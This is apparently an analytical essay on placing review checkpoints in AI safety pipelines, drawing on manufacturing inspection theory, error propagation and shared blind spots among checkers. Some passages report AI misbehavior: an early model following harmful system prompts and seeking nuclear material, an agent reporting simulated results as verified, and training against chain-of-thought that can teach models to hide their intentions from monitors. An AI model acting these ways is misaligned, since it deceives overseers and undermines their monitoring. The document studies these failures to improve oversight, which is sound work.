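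A hypothetical production line with two possible inspections shows how it can fail. The first inspection costs $1 per part and catches half of the defects. The second comes later, costs $4 per part and catches 90% of defects, even among those the first inspection missed. Each escaped defect costs $100, and repairs are free. The table gives the average cost per part, with the cheapest option in bold.

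| Share of parts defective | No inspection | First only | Second only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **$1.00** | $1.50 | $4.10 | $5.05 |
| 5% | $5.00 | **$3.50** | $4.50 | $5.25 |
| 10% | $10.00 | $6.00 | **$5.00** | $5.50 |
| 30% | $30.00 | $16.00 | $7.00 | **$6.50** |

The first inspection is worth having at defect rates of 5% and 30%, but not at 10%. At 10%, there are enough defects to justify the better, later inspection, which leaves too few for the cheap first one to pay for itself. To judge an early checkpoint, a team therefore needs to know both the early error rate and what the later checkpoint will catch.

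Many later models went back to assuming that inspectors make no errors. Of the 61 models Shetwan and colleagues classified, 35 make this assumption, 23 allow both missed defects and false alarms, and three allow only missed defects. They also found that most of the analytical models covered only three to five workstations, which they considered too few for real factories. When they tried to calculate the cost of every layout themselves, the method became impractical beyond about 18 workstations. Safety pipelines avoid this problem because they are short. A pipeline with five possible checkpoints has 32 layouts, and a spreadsheet can evaluate them all.

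Finding the right numbers for the spreadsheet is harder. Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, describe what they believed was the first use of such a model in a working factory. A Hewlett-Packard plant tested every circuit board three times, first measuring the individual components, then simulating the board's working conditions, and finally examining the finished product. Managers suspected the plant was testing too much.

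Chevalier and Wein's model adds up the cost of testing, repairs and defects that reach customers, and it allows for defects that only later tests can detect. But they could not estimate its inputs well enough to find the best policy, even after an experiment that produced nearly 24,000 measurements. A board's condition at each test depended on the tests before it, and all of the plant's records came from a single testing policy, so the records could not show what would have happened under another one. A safety team that has always reviewed at release has the same problem, because it has no record of what a reviewer would have caught earlier.

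With rougher estimates, Chevalier and Wein still found cheaper layouts for three representative types of board. They proposed dropping the second test for one type (an estimated 20% saving in inspection cost), the first test for another (6.5%), and both the first and last tests for the third (23%). The last test had found few defects on the third type, so a final inspection is not always worth its cost.

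The plant's engineers used parts of the model for about two years, until product changes made it obsolete. They believed it had saved a significant amount of money but could not separate its effect from everything else that had changed.

### The cost of a layout

These models lead to a general formula for the cost of a layout of human checkpoints. It extends the earlier formula for a single error to several stages and checks. The stages are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each checkpoint has the number of the stage it follows.

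| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| k_j | Cost of the check at checkpoint j, including time spent on false alarms |
| p_i | Expected number of errors that stage i makes in one round |
| d_ij | Detection rate of checkpoint j for errors from stage i |
| q_ij | Probability that checkpoint j is the first to catch an error from stage i |
| R_j | Rework after checkpoint j catches an error |
| e_i | Probability that an error from stage i gets past every checkpoint |
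| L | Loss from an escaped error |

The expected cost of one round is:

C = Σ_j k_j + Σ_i p_i × (Σ_j q_ij × R_j + e_i × L)

The sign Σ_j means a sum over all the checkpoints in the layout, and Σ_i means a sum over all the stages. The first part of the formula is the cost of the checks, and the second is the cost of the errors.

The detection rates determine q_ij and e_i. To be the first to catch an error, a checkpoint has to detect it after every earlier checkpoint has missed it. An error escapes if all the checkpoints after it miss it:

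q_ij = d_ij × the product of (1 − d_ih) over the checkpoints h from stage i up to, but not including, j

e_i = the product of (1 − d_ij) over all the checkpoints j from stage i onward

A checkpoint can't catch errors from a later stage, so d_ij is zero whenever checkpoint j comes before stage i. If two checkpoints have detection rates of 80% and 50% for errors from the first stage, the first catches 80% of them, the second catches half of the remaining 20%, and 10% escape.

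Multiplying the miss rates in this way assumes that the two checks are independent, meaning the second is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error from the same stage. If some errors are hard for every reviewer to see, the second check will catch fewer errors than the formula predicts.

The formula holds even if the stages' errors are not independent, because expected costs add up the same way whether errors come singly or in clusters. It assumes that the team fully repairs every error it catches and introduces no new ones in the process. *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit from a Serial Production Line* (Raviv, 2012) relaxes this last assumption. In that model, a defective item goes back to the start of the stretch that the inspection covers and may fail again. If 80% of items pass inspection each time, an item goes through the stretch 1.25 times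 on average.

False alarms can make up a large part of k_j. At the Hewlett-Packard plant, about 55% of the components that the first test rejected had no defect. Chevalier and Wein assumed that a false alarm cost as much as a real defect, because finding the cause of a bad reading took far more effort than the repair.

### An example with perfect inspectors

The following example applies the formula to a safety pipeline with three stages: threat definition, data and training. The figures are invented, and both the work and the harm from an escaped error are measured in hours.

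| Stage | Expected errors per round | Cost of a check after the stage | Rework if the check catches an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat definition | 0.10 | 2 | 2 |
| Data | 0.06 | 2 | 10 |
| Training | 0.04 | 2 | 20 |

An escaped error takes 1,000 hours to deal with. The amount of rework depends only on where someone catches the error, regardless of the stage where it occurred. The figures are close to the earlier estimates for Sangfor's pipeline. Every inspector catches all earlier errors and raises no false alarms.

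With no checks, the pipeline releases 0.20 errors per round on average and loses 0.20 × 1,000 = 200 hours to them. A check just before release catches all of them. The check takes 2 hours and rework takes 0.20 × 20 = 4 hours, for a total of 6. The table compares all eight layouts.

| Checkpoints | Checks | Rework | Escaped errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| After definition | 2 | 0.2 | 100 | 102.2 |
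| After data | 2 | 1.6 | 40 | 43.6 |
| Before release | 2 | 4 | 0 | **6** |
| After definition and after data | 4 | 0.8 | 40 | 44.8 |
| After definition and before release | 4 | 2.2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| After data and before release | 4 | 2.4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| All three | 6 | 1.6 | 0 | 7.6 |

A team that has room for only one checkpoint should put it before release. A check after definition takes 17 times as many hours overall, because it cannot catch errors from the data and training stages. Although half of all errors start in the definition, a reviewer there still leaves 100 hours of expected loss.

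Dynamic programming gives the same answer without calculating the total hours for every layout. A layout with a checkpoint after data takes 3.6 hours up to that point if it skips the checkpoint after definition, and 4.8 if it includes it. Up to a checkpoint before release, the total is 6 hours with no earlier check, 6.2 with a check after definition and 6.4 with a check after data. Every layout without a release check takes at least 43.6 hours, so a single check before release is best.

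Deming's rule explains why an earlier check adds so little. Once a perfect inspector checks the work before release, an error in the definition can no longer cause a 1,000-hour loss. An error missed early takes 20 hours to rework instead of 2, so A is 18 hours. A 2-hour check then saves more time than it takes only if the definition contains more than 2/18, or 0.11, errors per round. The example has 0.10, slightly below that threshold.

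This case is the most favorable one for inspecting only at the end. The first premise of the argument for doing so, that early work takes little time to replace, is roughly true here because rework never exceeds 20 hours. The third premise, that an early error will be detected at a later check, is true by construction.

### What the example assumes

The result depends mainly on the last inspector catching every earlier error, because perfect inspection before release removes all 200 hours of expected loss. If that inspector missed one error in a hundred, the expected loss from escaped errors would be 2 hours per round, as much time as the check itself takes.

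Classical models often assume that each inspection catches every defect introduced since the previous one. Trippi's inspectors test for every type of defect that could have arisen in that stretch and never overlook one. Raviv's stations are equally reliable, so a factory with a station at the end of the line ships only sound products. However, Raviv's model lets the planner account for parts that become impractical to inspect. A circuit board may be impractical to inspect once it is inside a laptop, for example, so the planner can rule out any layout that leaves the board unchecked until then.

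The example also assumes every check takes the same amount of time, although the release reviewer has to look for errors from three stages and the definition reviewer for errors from only one. Trippi and Raviv both let the cost of an inspection grow with the amount of work it covers. If a reviewer needed 2 hours for each stage covered, the release check alone would take 6 hours and the total would be 10 hours. Three separate checks would also take 6 hours, but they would catch errors sooner and reduce the total to 7.6 hours. The best layout would then have a checkpoint after every stage.

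Rework has a smaller effect. Using only a release check takes 12 minutes less in total than using both a definition check and a release check. That advantage disappears if rework at release takes more than 22 hours. A definition error at Sangfor could cause 30 hours of rework. In that case, the release check alone would take 7 hours per round, including rework, and adding a definition check would reduce the total to 6.2 hours. Saving less than an hour is still a weak reason to add a reviewer, so a team with a perfect release check could skip reviewing the early stages and lose little time.

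Two further assumptions favor simple layouts. Every escaped error counts as 1,000 lost hours, whatever its source. Each round also starts afresh, so an error in one update doesn't affect the next.

### Where the comparison with factories is weak

Factory models average costs over many units. Trippi thought his method would be most useful for large lots, because collecting the data takes so much effort. The Hewlett-Packard plant made between 1,000 and 10,000 boards of each type per year. Sangfor's pipeline faced only 15 threats in three months.

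A team can learn little about error rates from such small numbers. If one threat definition in ten contained a serious error, the team would have about a 21% chance of seeing 15 sound definitions in a row. Even if it knew that all 15 were sound, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 18%. In the example, the break-even rate for adding a definition check is 11%, so the team could not tell from a perfect record over three months whether the check was worthwhile.

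The comparison is stronger within the data stage. A round at Sangfor generates about 4,000 samples, a large lot. A team can check a few hundred labels and estimate the rate of ordinary labeling mistakes fairly well. But all 4,000 samples come from one threat definition, so they count as only one observation for estimating how often definitions are wrong.

The theory also requires stable error rates. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) explains that a process is in statistical control when its results vary only at random around a stable level. A manufacturer can then use past results to predict quality and cost. Without such control, Deming writes, the manufacturer "can make no rational prediction." Raviv likewise limits the inspection allocation models to lines in statistical control. Deming adds that manufacturing processes are not naturally in statistical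 control, so workers have to achieve it by finding and removing unusual causes of variation one at a time.

That state is harder to reach in a safety pipeline. One round may concern gambling and the next requests in classical Chinese, and there is little reason to expect the same error rate in both. People who want to get around the guardrail also change their methods in response to each update, a problem manufacturers do not have with raw materials.

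Escaped errors are hard to count in both manufacturing and AI pipelines. Chevalier and Wein treated each failure during the warranty period as a defect that the tests had missed. The nearest equivalent in an AI pipeline is a harmful request that the new guardrail lets through and someone later finds. If monitoring misses such requests too, the team will underestimate how many errors escape and may conclude that its last check is nearly perfect.

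Factories also have a clearer standard for what counts as a defect. One of the resistors that Chevalier and Wein studied was sound if its resistance was between 99 and 101 ohms. The test equipment could misread the value, but engineers agreed on what it should be. Two careful AI safety reviewers may disagree about whether an explanation of betting odds encourages gambling. One would then count flagging it as a caught error and the other as a false alarm, so the detection rate isn't well defined until the team decides whose verdict counts.

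Deming regarded measurement as a process that itself needs statistical control, and he would not call something a method of measurement unless at least some operators could get stable results with it. A team can apply a version of this test by giving the same samples to several reviewers and comparing their verdicts. Agreement would show that the reviewers apply the threat definition consistently, but not that the definition covers the right cases, because they judge the samples against that same definition.

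## How an error moves through the stages

The factory calculations assigned the same loss to every escaped error, whether it arose at the first stage or the last. That is reasonable if errors stay the same size as they move through the pipeline, which is the second premise of the argument for placing review only at the end.

A stage can block an error that enters it, pass it on unchanged, or amplify it. When a stage amplifies an error, one mistake can spoil many items or push the result further from the correct one.

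A stage's gain is the size of the error that leaves it divided by the size of the error that entered. The gain is 0 if the stage blocks the error, between 0 and 1 if it shrinks the error, 1 if it passes the error on unchanged, and more than 1 if it amplifies the error. Gains multiply along the pipeline, so an error that passes through stages with gains of 4 and 3 ends up 12 times its original size. An error made at the last stage keeps its original size. The second premise is, in effect, that no stage has a gain above 1.

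### Stream of variation

Manufacturing engineers calculate such gains with a theory called stream of variation, developed largely for car bodies. *Diagnosability Analysis of Multi-Station Manufacturing Processes* (Ding, Shi and Ceglarek, 2002) says the name compares the flow of quality information through a factory to a river. *Time-Based Competition in Multistage Manufacturing* (Ceglarek, Huang and colleagues, 2004) reports that a car body has 150 to 250 sheet metal parts, and that at least 25 to 35 stations hold them in position for welding. Pins hold each part in place. If a pin is worn or bent, the part is welded slightly out of position, and the next station positions the assembly by holes that are already out of place.

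Two equations describe the process:

x_k = A × x_(k−1) + B × u_k + w_k

y_k = C × x_k + v_k

Here x_k is the deviation after station k, and u_k is the error in that station's pins. A describes how the earlier deviation changes when the part moves to a new set of pins, and B describes how the new pin error affects the part. The sensor readings, y_k, measure x_k only indirectly, and C describes which points the sensors measure. The term w_k covers small effects that the model leaves out, and v_k is sensor noise. In a real factory, x_k is a long list of position errors, and engineers derive the matrices A, B and C from the design of the product and its fixtures.

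To see how errors accumulate, suppose each of three stations adds a 1 mm error. Any existing error doubles on the move to the second station and is multiplied by 1.5 on the move to the third.

| After station | Total deviation | Due to station 1 | Due to station 2 | Due to station 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 mm | 1 mm | | |
| 2 | 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 mm | 2 mm | 1 mm | |
| 3 | 1.5 × 3 + 1 = 5.5 mm | 3 mm | 1.5 mm | 1 mm |

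All three stations introduce errors of the same size, but the first causes more than half of the final deviation. Its share is even larger if the errors are random and independent, because their variances add. With a standard deviation of 1 mm at each station, the final variance is 9 + 2.25 + 1 = 12.25, and the final standard deviation is 3.5 mm. Halving the error at the first station would reduce this to 2.3 mm, but halving the error at the last would reduce it only to 3.4 mm. If both moves halved earlier deviations instead, the last station would contribute most to the final deviation.

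Errors in a car body often grow through simple leverage. When one of two pins is out of place, the part turns around the other, and an edge three times as far from that pivot as the faulty pin moves three times as far. Other points on the part may hardly move. In an example from Ding and colleagues, a 1 mm error in one pin at the first station shifts the coordinates measured on that part at the end of the line by 0.14 to 1.21 mm. An inspector who measured only the point that moved least would conclude that the error had almost disappeared.

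### Placing sensors to tell errors apart

The inspectors in the allocation models remove defective parts. Sensors can also help engineers find the station that causes the defects. *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding, 2006) covers both problems. Charts of measurements on the finished product can show that a fault has occurred, but engineers still have to work out which of many possible faults it is.

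Suppose the 5.5 mm in the example is the deviation at the right edge of the part, and a second sensor measures the left edge. A third sensor is available after the first station. The table gives the reading a 1 mm error at each station would produce.

| Source of a 1 mm error | Right edge, at the end | Left edge, at the end | After station 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Station 1 | 3 mm | 3 mm | 1 mm |
| Station 2 | 1.5 mm | 0 | 0 |
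| Station 3 | 1 mm | 1 mm | 0 |

The left-edge sensor distinguishes errors at station 2, which move only the right edge, from errors at stations 1 and 3, but it can't tell those two stations apart. If both edges are off by 3 mm, the cause may be a 1 mm error at station 1 or a 3 mm error at station 3, and measuring the edges more precisely would not reveal which. The sensor after station 1 would, because it reads 1 mm if the error occurred at station 1 and zero if it occurred at station 3.

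Ceglarek and colleagues treat each fault as a pattern of readings and compare patterns by the angle between them. They simulated 500 car-body assemblies with one faulty pin at the first station. The measured pattern was within 3 degrees of the one predicted for that pin, and the nearest alternative was 19 degrees from that prediction, so the fault was easy to diagnose. But sideways errors in two other pins at the station produced patterns identical to each other at the end of the line.

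*Optimal Sensor Distribution for Variation Diagnosis in Multistation Assembly Processes* (Ding, Kim and colleagues, 2003) used such patterns to decide where sensors should go. Its example has three stations, four parts and 18 possible pin faults. Four sensors at the last station supplied 16 independent equations for the 18 unknowns, or 88.9% of the information needed. Doubling the number of sensors there added no information, but adding one sensor at the first station raised the figure to 100%. Five sensors were therefore enough, while measuring every part fully at every station would take 20.

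The missing information was lost when the first two parts, now welded together, moved to a different set of pins. Ding and colleagues proved that information about a station's faults is either lost at the next move or kept through all later ones, so a sensor partway down the line can't recover lost information. Their procedure starts with sensors at the end of the line and works backward, adding sensors at an earlier station only if some of that station's faults can't be identified from further down.

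The F1 score on the new threat is measured at the end of the safety pipeline, so a score of 88 could result from either a badly drawn boundary or clumsy rewriting of the samples. A larger test set of the same kind would make the score more precise without separating the two causes. Scoring each type of request separately might help. A person could often tell the causes apart by reading 50 generated samples, because clumsy rewriting is visible in the text, while a boundary error produces fluent samples with the wrong label.

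The numerical side of the theory transfers less well to AI pipelines. Engineers can derive the matrices A and B from drawings, and small position errors combine almost linearly. Nobody has comparable matrices for a language model that writes training data, and a small change to its instructions may have no effect or a very large one. Even for factories, *State space modeling of variation propagation in multistage machining systems* (2026), a case study from an engine manufacturer, calls accurate modeling of this kind challenging.

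### Errors in data

*Modeling Data and Process Quality in Multi-Input, Multi-Output Information Systems* (Ballou and Pazer, 1985) develops a similar approach for information systems, where stages pass on records and calculations instead of metal parts. It starts from a diagram of how data move through an organization and describes the errors in each input and the errors that each processing step adds. An algorithm then tracks how each step changes these errors and produces an expression for how large they can be in the final reports. A manager can use these expressions to compare quality controls at different points before paying for any of them.

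The effect of a data error depends on how many later calculations use the faulty item. Suppose a company adds up 100 foreign orders of equal value. If a clerk enters one order 10% too high, the total is 0.1% too high. If the clerk enters the exchange rate 10% too high, every converted order is 10% too high, and so is the total. If a manager only wants to know whether sales passed a target, either error might reverse the answer or make no difference.

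### One bad sample and one bad boundary

A single malformed sample in Sangfor's safety pipeline would be one of about 4,000, and validation may catch it. If it gets through, it is one of roughly 2,400 samples that reach training, since a typical round keeps about 60%. The retrained guardrail will probably behave the same as it would have without that sample.

An error in the threat definition can affect every label that depends on it. Suppose one sentence in the definition wrongly classifies a kind of betting advice as harmless, and a tenth of the generated samples contain such advice. That sentence then produces 400 wrong labels. The validation agent takes its judging rules from the same definition, so it may approve them all.

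Sample selection could make the problem worse. SESG keeps every sample that the current guardrail gets wrong but only some of the easy ones. If the current guardrail already blocks this kind of advice, its correct verdicts would disagree with the wrong labels and count as errors. All 400 mislabeled samples would then stay in the training set, and their share would rise from 10% of the batch to 17% of the 2,400 samples kept. If the guardrail was already letting the advice through, its verdicts would agree with the labels, and selection would not raise their share in this way. The new guardrail generalizes from the labels it is trained on, so it is likely to let through betting advice even when the wording differs from every sample.

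The second premise is therefore right about errors in individual items but wrong about errors in anything that later stages use as an instruction. Before it has data on error rates, a team can apply this distinction by asking how many later outputs depend on each piece of work. The threat definition, judging rules and training settings affect thousands of samples, while a single generated sample affects almost nothing else.

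A large error is not always dangerous, however, because it may be easy to notice. Zhang and colleagues compared A3's agent with a simpler method that used fixed training settings, tuned by hand for the Qwen model. Reusing those settings on the Llama model cut its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, from 46% to 12%. A3's agent chose its own settings for Llama, so the damage affected only the comparison method, and Zhang and colleagues left the comparison out of their results.

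An inappropriate setting had ruined the whole model, so the gain was enormous. But any test of general ability would show a 34-point drop, and A3's own limit allows a loss of at most 1%. A check at the end is enough to catch an error like this. The mislabeled betting advice could do more harm, because general ability would remain intact, and the score on the new threat would too if the test set followed the same faulty definition.

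### The claim that ten stages at 95% give 60%

A common calculation suggests that long pipelines are unreliable even if every stage is good. If each of ten stages is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Lin and Yeh give this figure in *meta-pipe* (2026) for their ten-stage pipeline, which uses language models to find medical studies, extract their results, combine them statistically and write up a systematic review. They say the calculation substantially overstates the problem, for three reasons.

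Lin and Yeh's first point is that people correct some of the errors. The pipeline has five points where a person must make a decision, starting with the research question and the rules for which studies qualify. If checks caught 80% of the errors at each stage, the error rate per stage would fall from 5% to 1%, and the chance of an error-free run would rise to 90%. Lin and Yeh have no validation data to show that their reviewers catch errors well, and they leave open whether human oversight improves or worsens the pipeline's accuracy.

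They also point out that many errors don't compound. If the software wrongly rejects a study, that study is missing from every later stage, but the remaining studies are unaffected. This is true of an isolated mistake, but a badly worded eligibility rule could remove every study of a certain kind, which would bias the combined result.

The last reason is that ordinary statistical software runs some of the stages, so those stages add no language-model errors. With one such stage the chance of an error-free run is 63%, and with three it is 70%. This makes less difference than the other two reasons.

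The calculation also treats a run as either right or wrong. For a stage that labels 4,000 samples per round, 95% accuracy usually means about 200 wrong labels in every round, not one worthless round in 20. The errors of different stages are probably not independent either. In the extreme case, all ten stages would fail on the same runs, and 95% of runs would be free of errors.

The calculation has a more basic flaw as a way to choose checkpoints. A product is the same in any order, so the result is 60% whether the weakest stage is first or last. The calculation also gives every error a gain of 1, so it doesn't show which errors spread.

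### Where errors enter long agent runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in November 2026, provides better evidence on how errors spread. It examines 95 runs from six systems in which teams of AI agents failed at long tasks, mostly answering research questions or writing programs. A language model read each run in full and recorded the earliest error whose effects reached the final failure. It also noted whether anything in the run contradicted the error, how the agents responded, and which kinds of control could have caught it.

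Most errors entered early. In the 88 runs from the larger of the two collections, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a median of 67% of the run later. About three quarters of the errors first affected the agents' plans or beliefs about the task. Poor decisions made with adequate information accounted for 42% of errors, and invented facts or results for 26%. In 74 of the 95 runs, the agents kept the wrong information and reused it.

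Agents often had the evidence they needed to stop the error. In 68 runs, something they had seen or written contradicted the error before the failure, but in 60 of those they did nothing about it. In one case, a verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were simulated and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error. A new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble.

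The study then lists the controls that would have encountered the error and could have acted on it. A run can count toward several controls.

| Control | Runs it would have reached |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits, set at the start | 67% |
| Rechecking beliefs against the outside world before acting | 43% |
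| Rules for stopping a run that is stuck | 40% |
| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

Restoring the agents to an earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a stopping rule, so a restored run would have repeated it. Sangfor's pipeline similarly reuses a faulty threat definition when it regenerates data.

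These results are a reason to define the task carefully and check early beliefs against evidence, but they do not measure how often early errors grow. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every error that an agent blocked in time. The instruction to record the earliest relevant error also shifts the recorded origins toward the start of the run. Human annotators had separately marked the decisive mistake in the same 88 runs. The language model chose the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11.

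The figures for controls are weaker still, because they are the language model's judgments about what each control could have reached. Nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. The low figure for human review is hard to interpret because none of the runs involved human reviewers.

### Training errors that developers found late

AI developers have described a few early mistakes in their own training. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 report on tests of the two models, describes two. In one, early versions of Opus 4 often followed harmful system prompts, which are instructions that a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. In a simulated test, an early version with a system prompt to act as a shopping assistant for illegal markets searched for weapons-grade nuclear material.

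While investigating this behavior, Anthropic's staff found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. They did not think the omission was the sole cause, and fixing the problem took several changes to the training. The final model very rarely behaved this way. Late tests had caught the behavior before release but had not identified its cause, and people found the omission only by investigating earlier stages.

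The other mistake began in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a body of text before any fine-tuning. The text included about 150,000 published transcripts from an experiment in which researchers told a model, as part of a fiction, that it worked with a poultry company called Jones Foods. The transcripts left out the instructions that explained the fiction. An early version of Opus 4 sometimes treated the invented details as real and reasoned about protecting the company's interests, even when a user had only asked how it was doing. Extra training removed most of this behavior. Anthropic found no sign that the transcripts had affected the model more broadly, so the error seems to have stayed within a narrow range of prompts.

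A third mistake lasted through several models. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering, and safety teams read it for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or penalizes this text, a model may learn to write reasoning that looks good but no longer reveals its intentions. Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that a technical error had exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward function, which scores a model's output during training. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that the same error had affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

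Such an error may have little effect. OpenAI also found that it had accidentally graded its models' reasoning. It investigated and concluded that this was unlikely to have changed much. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a Redwood Research reviewer largely agreed, estimating that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. These cases can't show how often early errors spread, because developers can only report the errors they find.

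Redwood Research suggests that someone who read 100 random examples of the reward function's input would probably have noticed the 8% error, if they knew the reasoning was not supposed to be there. If 8% of examples contain the error, the chance that a random 100 include none is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. Even 30 examples would include at least one faulty case 92% of the time.

Another error in Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of examples, so a reviewer reading a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of seeing an affected example. To catch such rare cases, Redwood Research proposes an automatic test that changes only the reasoning in a recorded example and checks whether the reward changes.

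## When a later check cannot see an earlier error

The argument for reviewing only the end of a pipeline also depends on later checks catching early errors. In the factory models, an inspector catches a fixed share of the errors from each stage, whatever their cause. In an AI pipeline, the cause of an error can also mislead the check that should have caught it. Such errors are called common-cause errors.

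If a carpenter cuts boards with a misprinted ruler and then checks them with the same ruler, every board will pass, no matter how many times the carpenter checks them. A single measurement with another ruler would reveal the problem.

### How a wrong boundary passes validation

In SESG, an error in the threat definition, like the misprinted ruler, can go unnoticed because the generation agent and the validation agent both work from that definition. Ming and colleagues include among their harmful gambling requests a question about which of two staking schemes is "more scientific" for Sic Bo, a dice game. Suppose the blue team meant to exempt academic analysis of gambling but accidentally exempted all mathematical discussion of betting. The staking question would then count as harmless. The generation agent would label many similar requests harmless, and the validation agent, following its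 judging rules, would approve those labels.

Two other steps would also miss the mistake. A language model writes a justification for each label, but its task is to support the label, so it will probably justify a wrong one too. A check on the whole batch tests only whether the harmless samples stay close to the subject of gambling, and they do.

Every agent has followed its instructions correctly. Using several models gives little protection because they share the instructions. Sangfor's generation agent uses GPT-5, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.1, which come from three developers and probably have different weaknesses, but all three would receive the same description of gambling. A human reviewer who judged the samples against the same definition would repeat the mistake.

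Jailbreak rounds are less exposed to wrong labels, because each rewritten request keeps the label of the plain request it came from. A faulty definition is more likely to leave something out than to cause wrong labels. For example, the definition of the classical Chinese jailbreak excludes harmful requests that state their purpose directly in classical Chinese. If that exclusion were a mistake, the batch check would probably miss it, because it tests for missing categories of harm, not missing styles.

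### How independent the release test is

The release test could still catch a wrong boundary, because it uses different material. Sangfor takes the harmful requests from production traffic that the guardrail let through, and most of the harmless ones from traffic it wrongly blocked. The team sets aside the examples in the threat definition before it draws the test set, so no example appears in both. If the generation agent's classical Chinese were unlike anything users write, the guardrail would score badly on real requests.

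However, every test request also needs a label. Ming and colleagues do not say who labels the traffic or whether that person works from the threat definition. At least part of the test depends on that definition, because the blue team wrote more harmless cases to probe "the same boundary" where traffic supplied too few.

The gambling test set shows how much the labels matter. Suppose 36 of its 357 harmful requests ask for mathematical betting advice, and the new guardrail lets all 36 through but otherwise does as well as the version Sangfor released.

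| | Correct labels | Labels that follow the faulty definition |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 317 | 317 |
| Harmful requests missed | 40 | 4 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 6 | 6 |
| F1 | 93.2 | 98.4 |
| Result | Repair | Release |

The guardrail gives the same verdicts in both columns. With faulty labels, it goes straight to customers. With correct labels, it falls short of 95 and goes to repair. Repair would probably fail because it would train on those faulty labels, so the threat would eventually reach the blue team.

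Even correct labels would not reveal a small gap. The guardrail could miss 24 more harmful requests than the released version did, almost 7% of the total, and still score 95.

Sangfor's tests on three published jailbreak methods are more independent, because other researchers invented the attacks. But these tests contain only harmful requests, so a guardrail that blocked everything would score 100. They also leave out gambling, territorial claims and dangerous safety advice, for which no public test existed. For threats like these, outside evidence comes mainly from customers. A bank, for example, can notice gambling requests getting through and judge them by its own standards, but only after the guardrail is in service.

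Whether a later check can catch an early error therefore depends on what the check shares with the step that produced the error. SESG's release test should be able to catch clumsy samples or a failed training run, but it can catch a wrong boundary only to the extent that its labels were made independently of that boundary.

### Why adding checks may not help

A simple formula shows how much shared blind spots matter. Suppose a pipeline has n checks, and a share ρ (rho) of errors is invisible to all of them. Each check independently catches a share d of the other errors.

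All the invisible errors escape. The visible errors make up 1 − ρ of the total, and n checks in a row miss (1 − d)^n of them. The share of all errors that escapes is:

ρ + (1 − ρ) × (1 − d)^n

This formula comes from *Autonomous Research Pipelines* (2026), an anonymous paper about a system of 12 AI agents that writes research papers in finance. The table shows the result when each check catches 80% of the errors it can see.

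| Number of checks | Escape rate with ρ = 0 | Escape rate with ρ = 0.02 | Escape rate with ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 21.6% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.9% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 2.8% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 10.0% |

Adding checks reduces only the second term, so the escape rate never falls below ρ. In the invented pipeline used earlier, the threat definition contains 0.10 errors per round on average, and each escaped error causes a loss of 1,000 hours. With three checks that share no blind spots, the expected loss from these errors would be 0.8 hours per round. If the checks shared a 10% blind spot, the expected loss would be 10.7 hours.

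A team cannot estimate ρ from the errors its checks catch, because errors that no check can detect never enter its records. It can plant errors and count how many get through, but this only covers the kinds of error that someone has thought of. To learn about the others, it has to wait for evidence from outside the pipeline, such as a customer's complaint.

Real errors vary in how hard they are to see, rather than being either visible or invisible, but the problem remains. Suppose each check catches 95% of the easier half of the errors and 50% of the harder half, an average of 72.5%. If all errors were equally hard to see, three checks would miss 2.1% of them. They actually miss 6.3%, because almost all the errors that reach the third check are from the harder half.

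### An error that 30 checkers missed

*Autonomous Research Pipelines* also reports an experiment on shared blind spots, in which two sizes of gpt-oss, an open language model, were asked to find 21 errors inserted into mathematical derivations. Without background information, the larger model found 85% of the errors and the smaller one 56%. One error confused how a market sets prices with how an investor should choose a portfolio. Both models missed it in all 15 of their attempts, and extra background on the derivation did not help.

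The paper reports that five other model families found this error in 24 of 25 follow-up trials, but in its own breakdown, ten of those trials used the same two gpt-oss models through another provider with a different prompt. Those models found the error nine times. The Llama, Gemma and Mistral models used in the other 15 trials found it every time.

Changing the question helped even without a change of provider. The original prompt required an answer in a fixed format. When the larger gpt-oss model received an open instruction to check the derivation for errors, it found the mistake in three of five trials. The blind spot therefore depended on both the model and the question. No trial gave the original prompt to another model family, so the effect of changing only the family is unknown.

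Asking openly raised the larger model's detection rate for deep conceptual errors from 74% to 94%, but lowered it for surface errors from 100% to 86%. Using both kinds of question would catch more errors than using either alone.

The experiment shows that shared blind spots exist, but not how common they are. One error in 21 is about 5%, but the errors were planted rather than sampled from the mistakes that agents make in real work. The paper also acknowledges that it may have a common-cause problem itself, because the system it studies helped to write it and the models' blind spots could have affected the analysis.

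Its detection rates do show why a weak but independent check can be valuable. Suppose the strong checker finds 85% of visible errors and ρ is 10%. Two copies of it miss 12.0% of all errors, and three copies miss 10.3%. One strong checker paired with an unrelated one that finds only 56% of errors also misses 10.3%. Two strong checkers and the unrelated one miss 5.3%, while any number of strong copies alone would miss at least 10%.

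### The case that automated research will hide its errors

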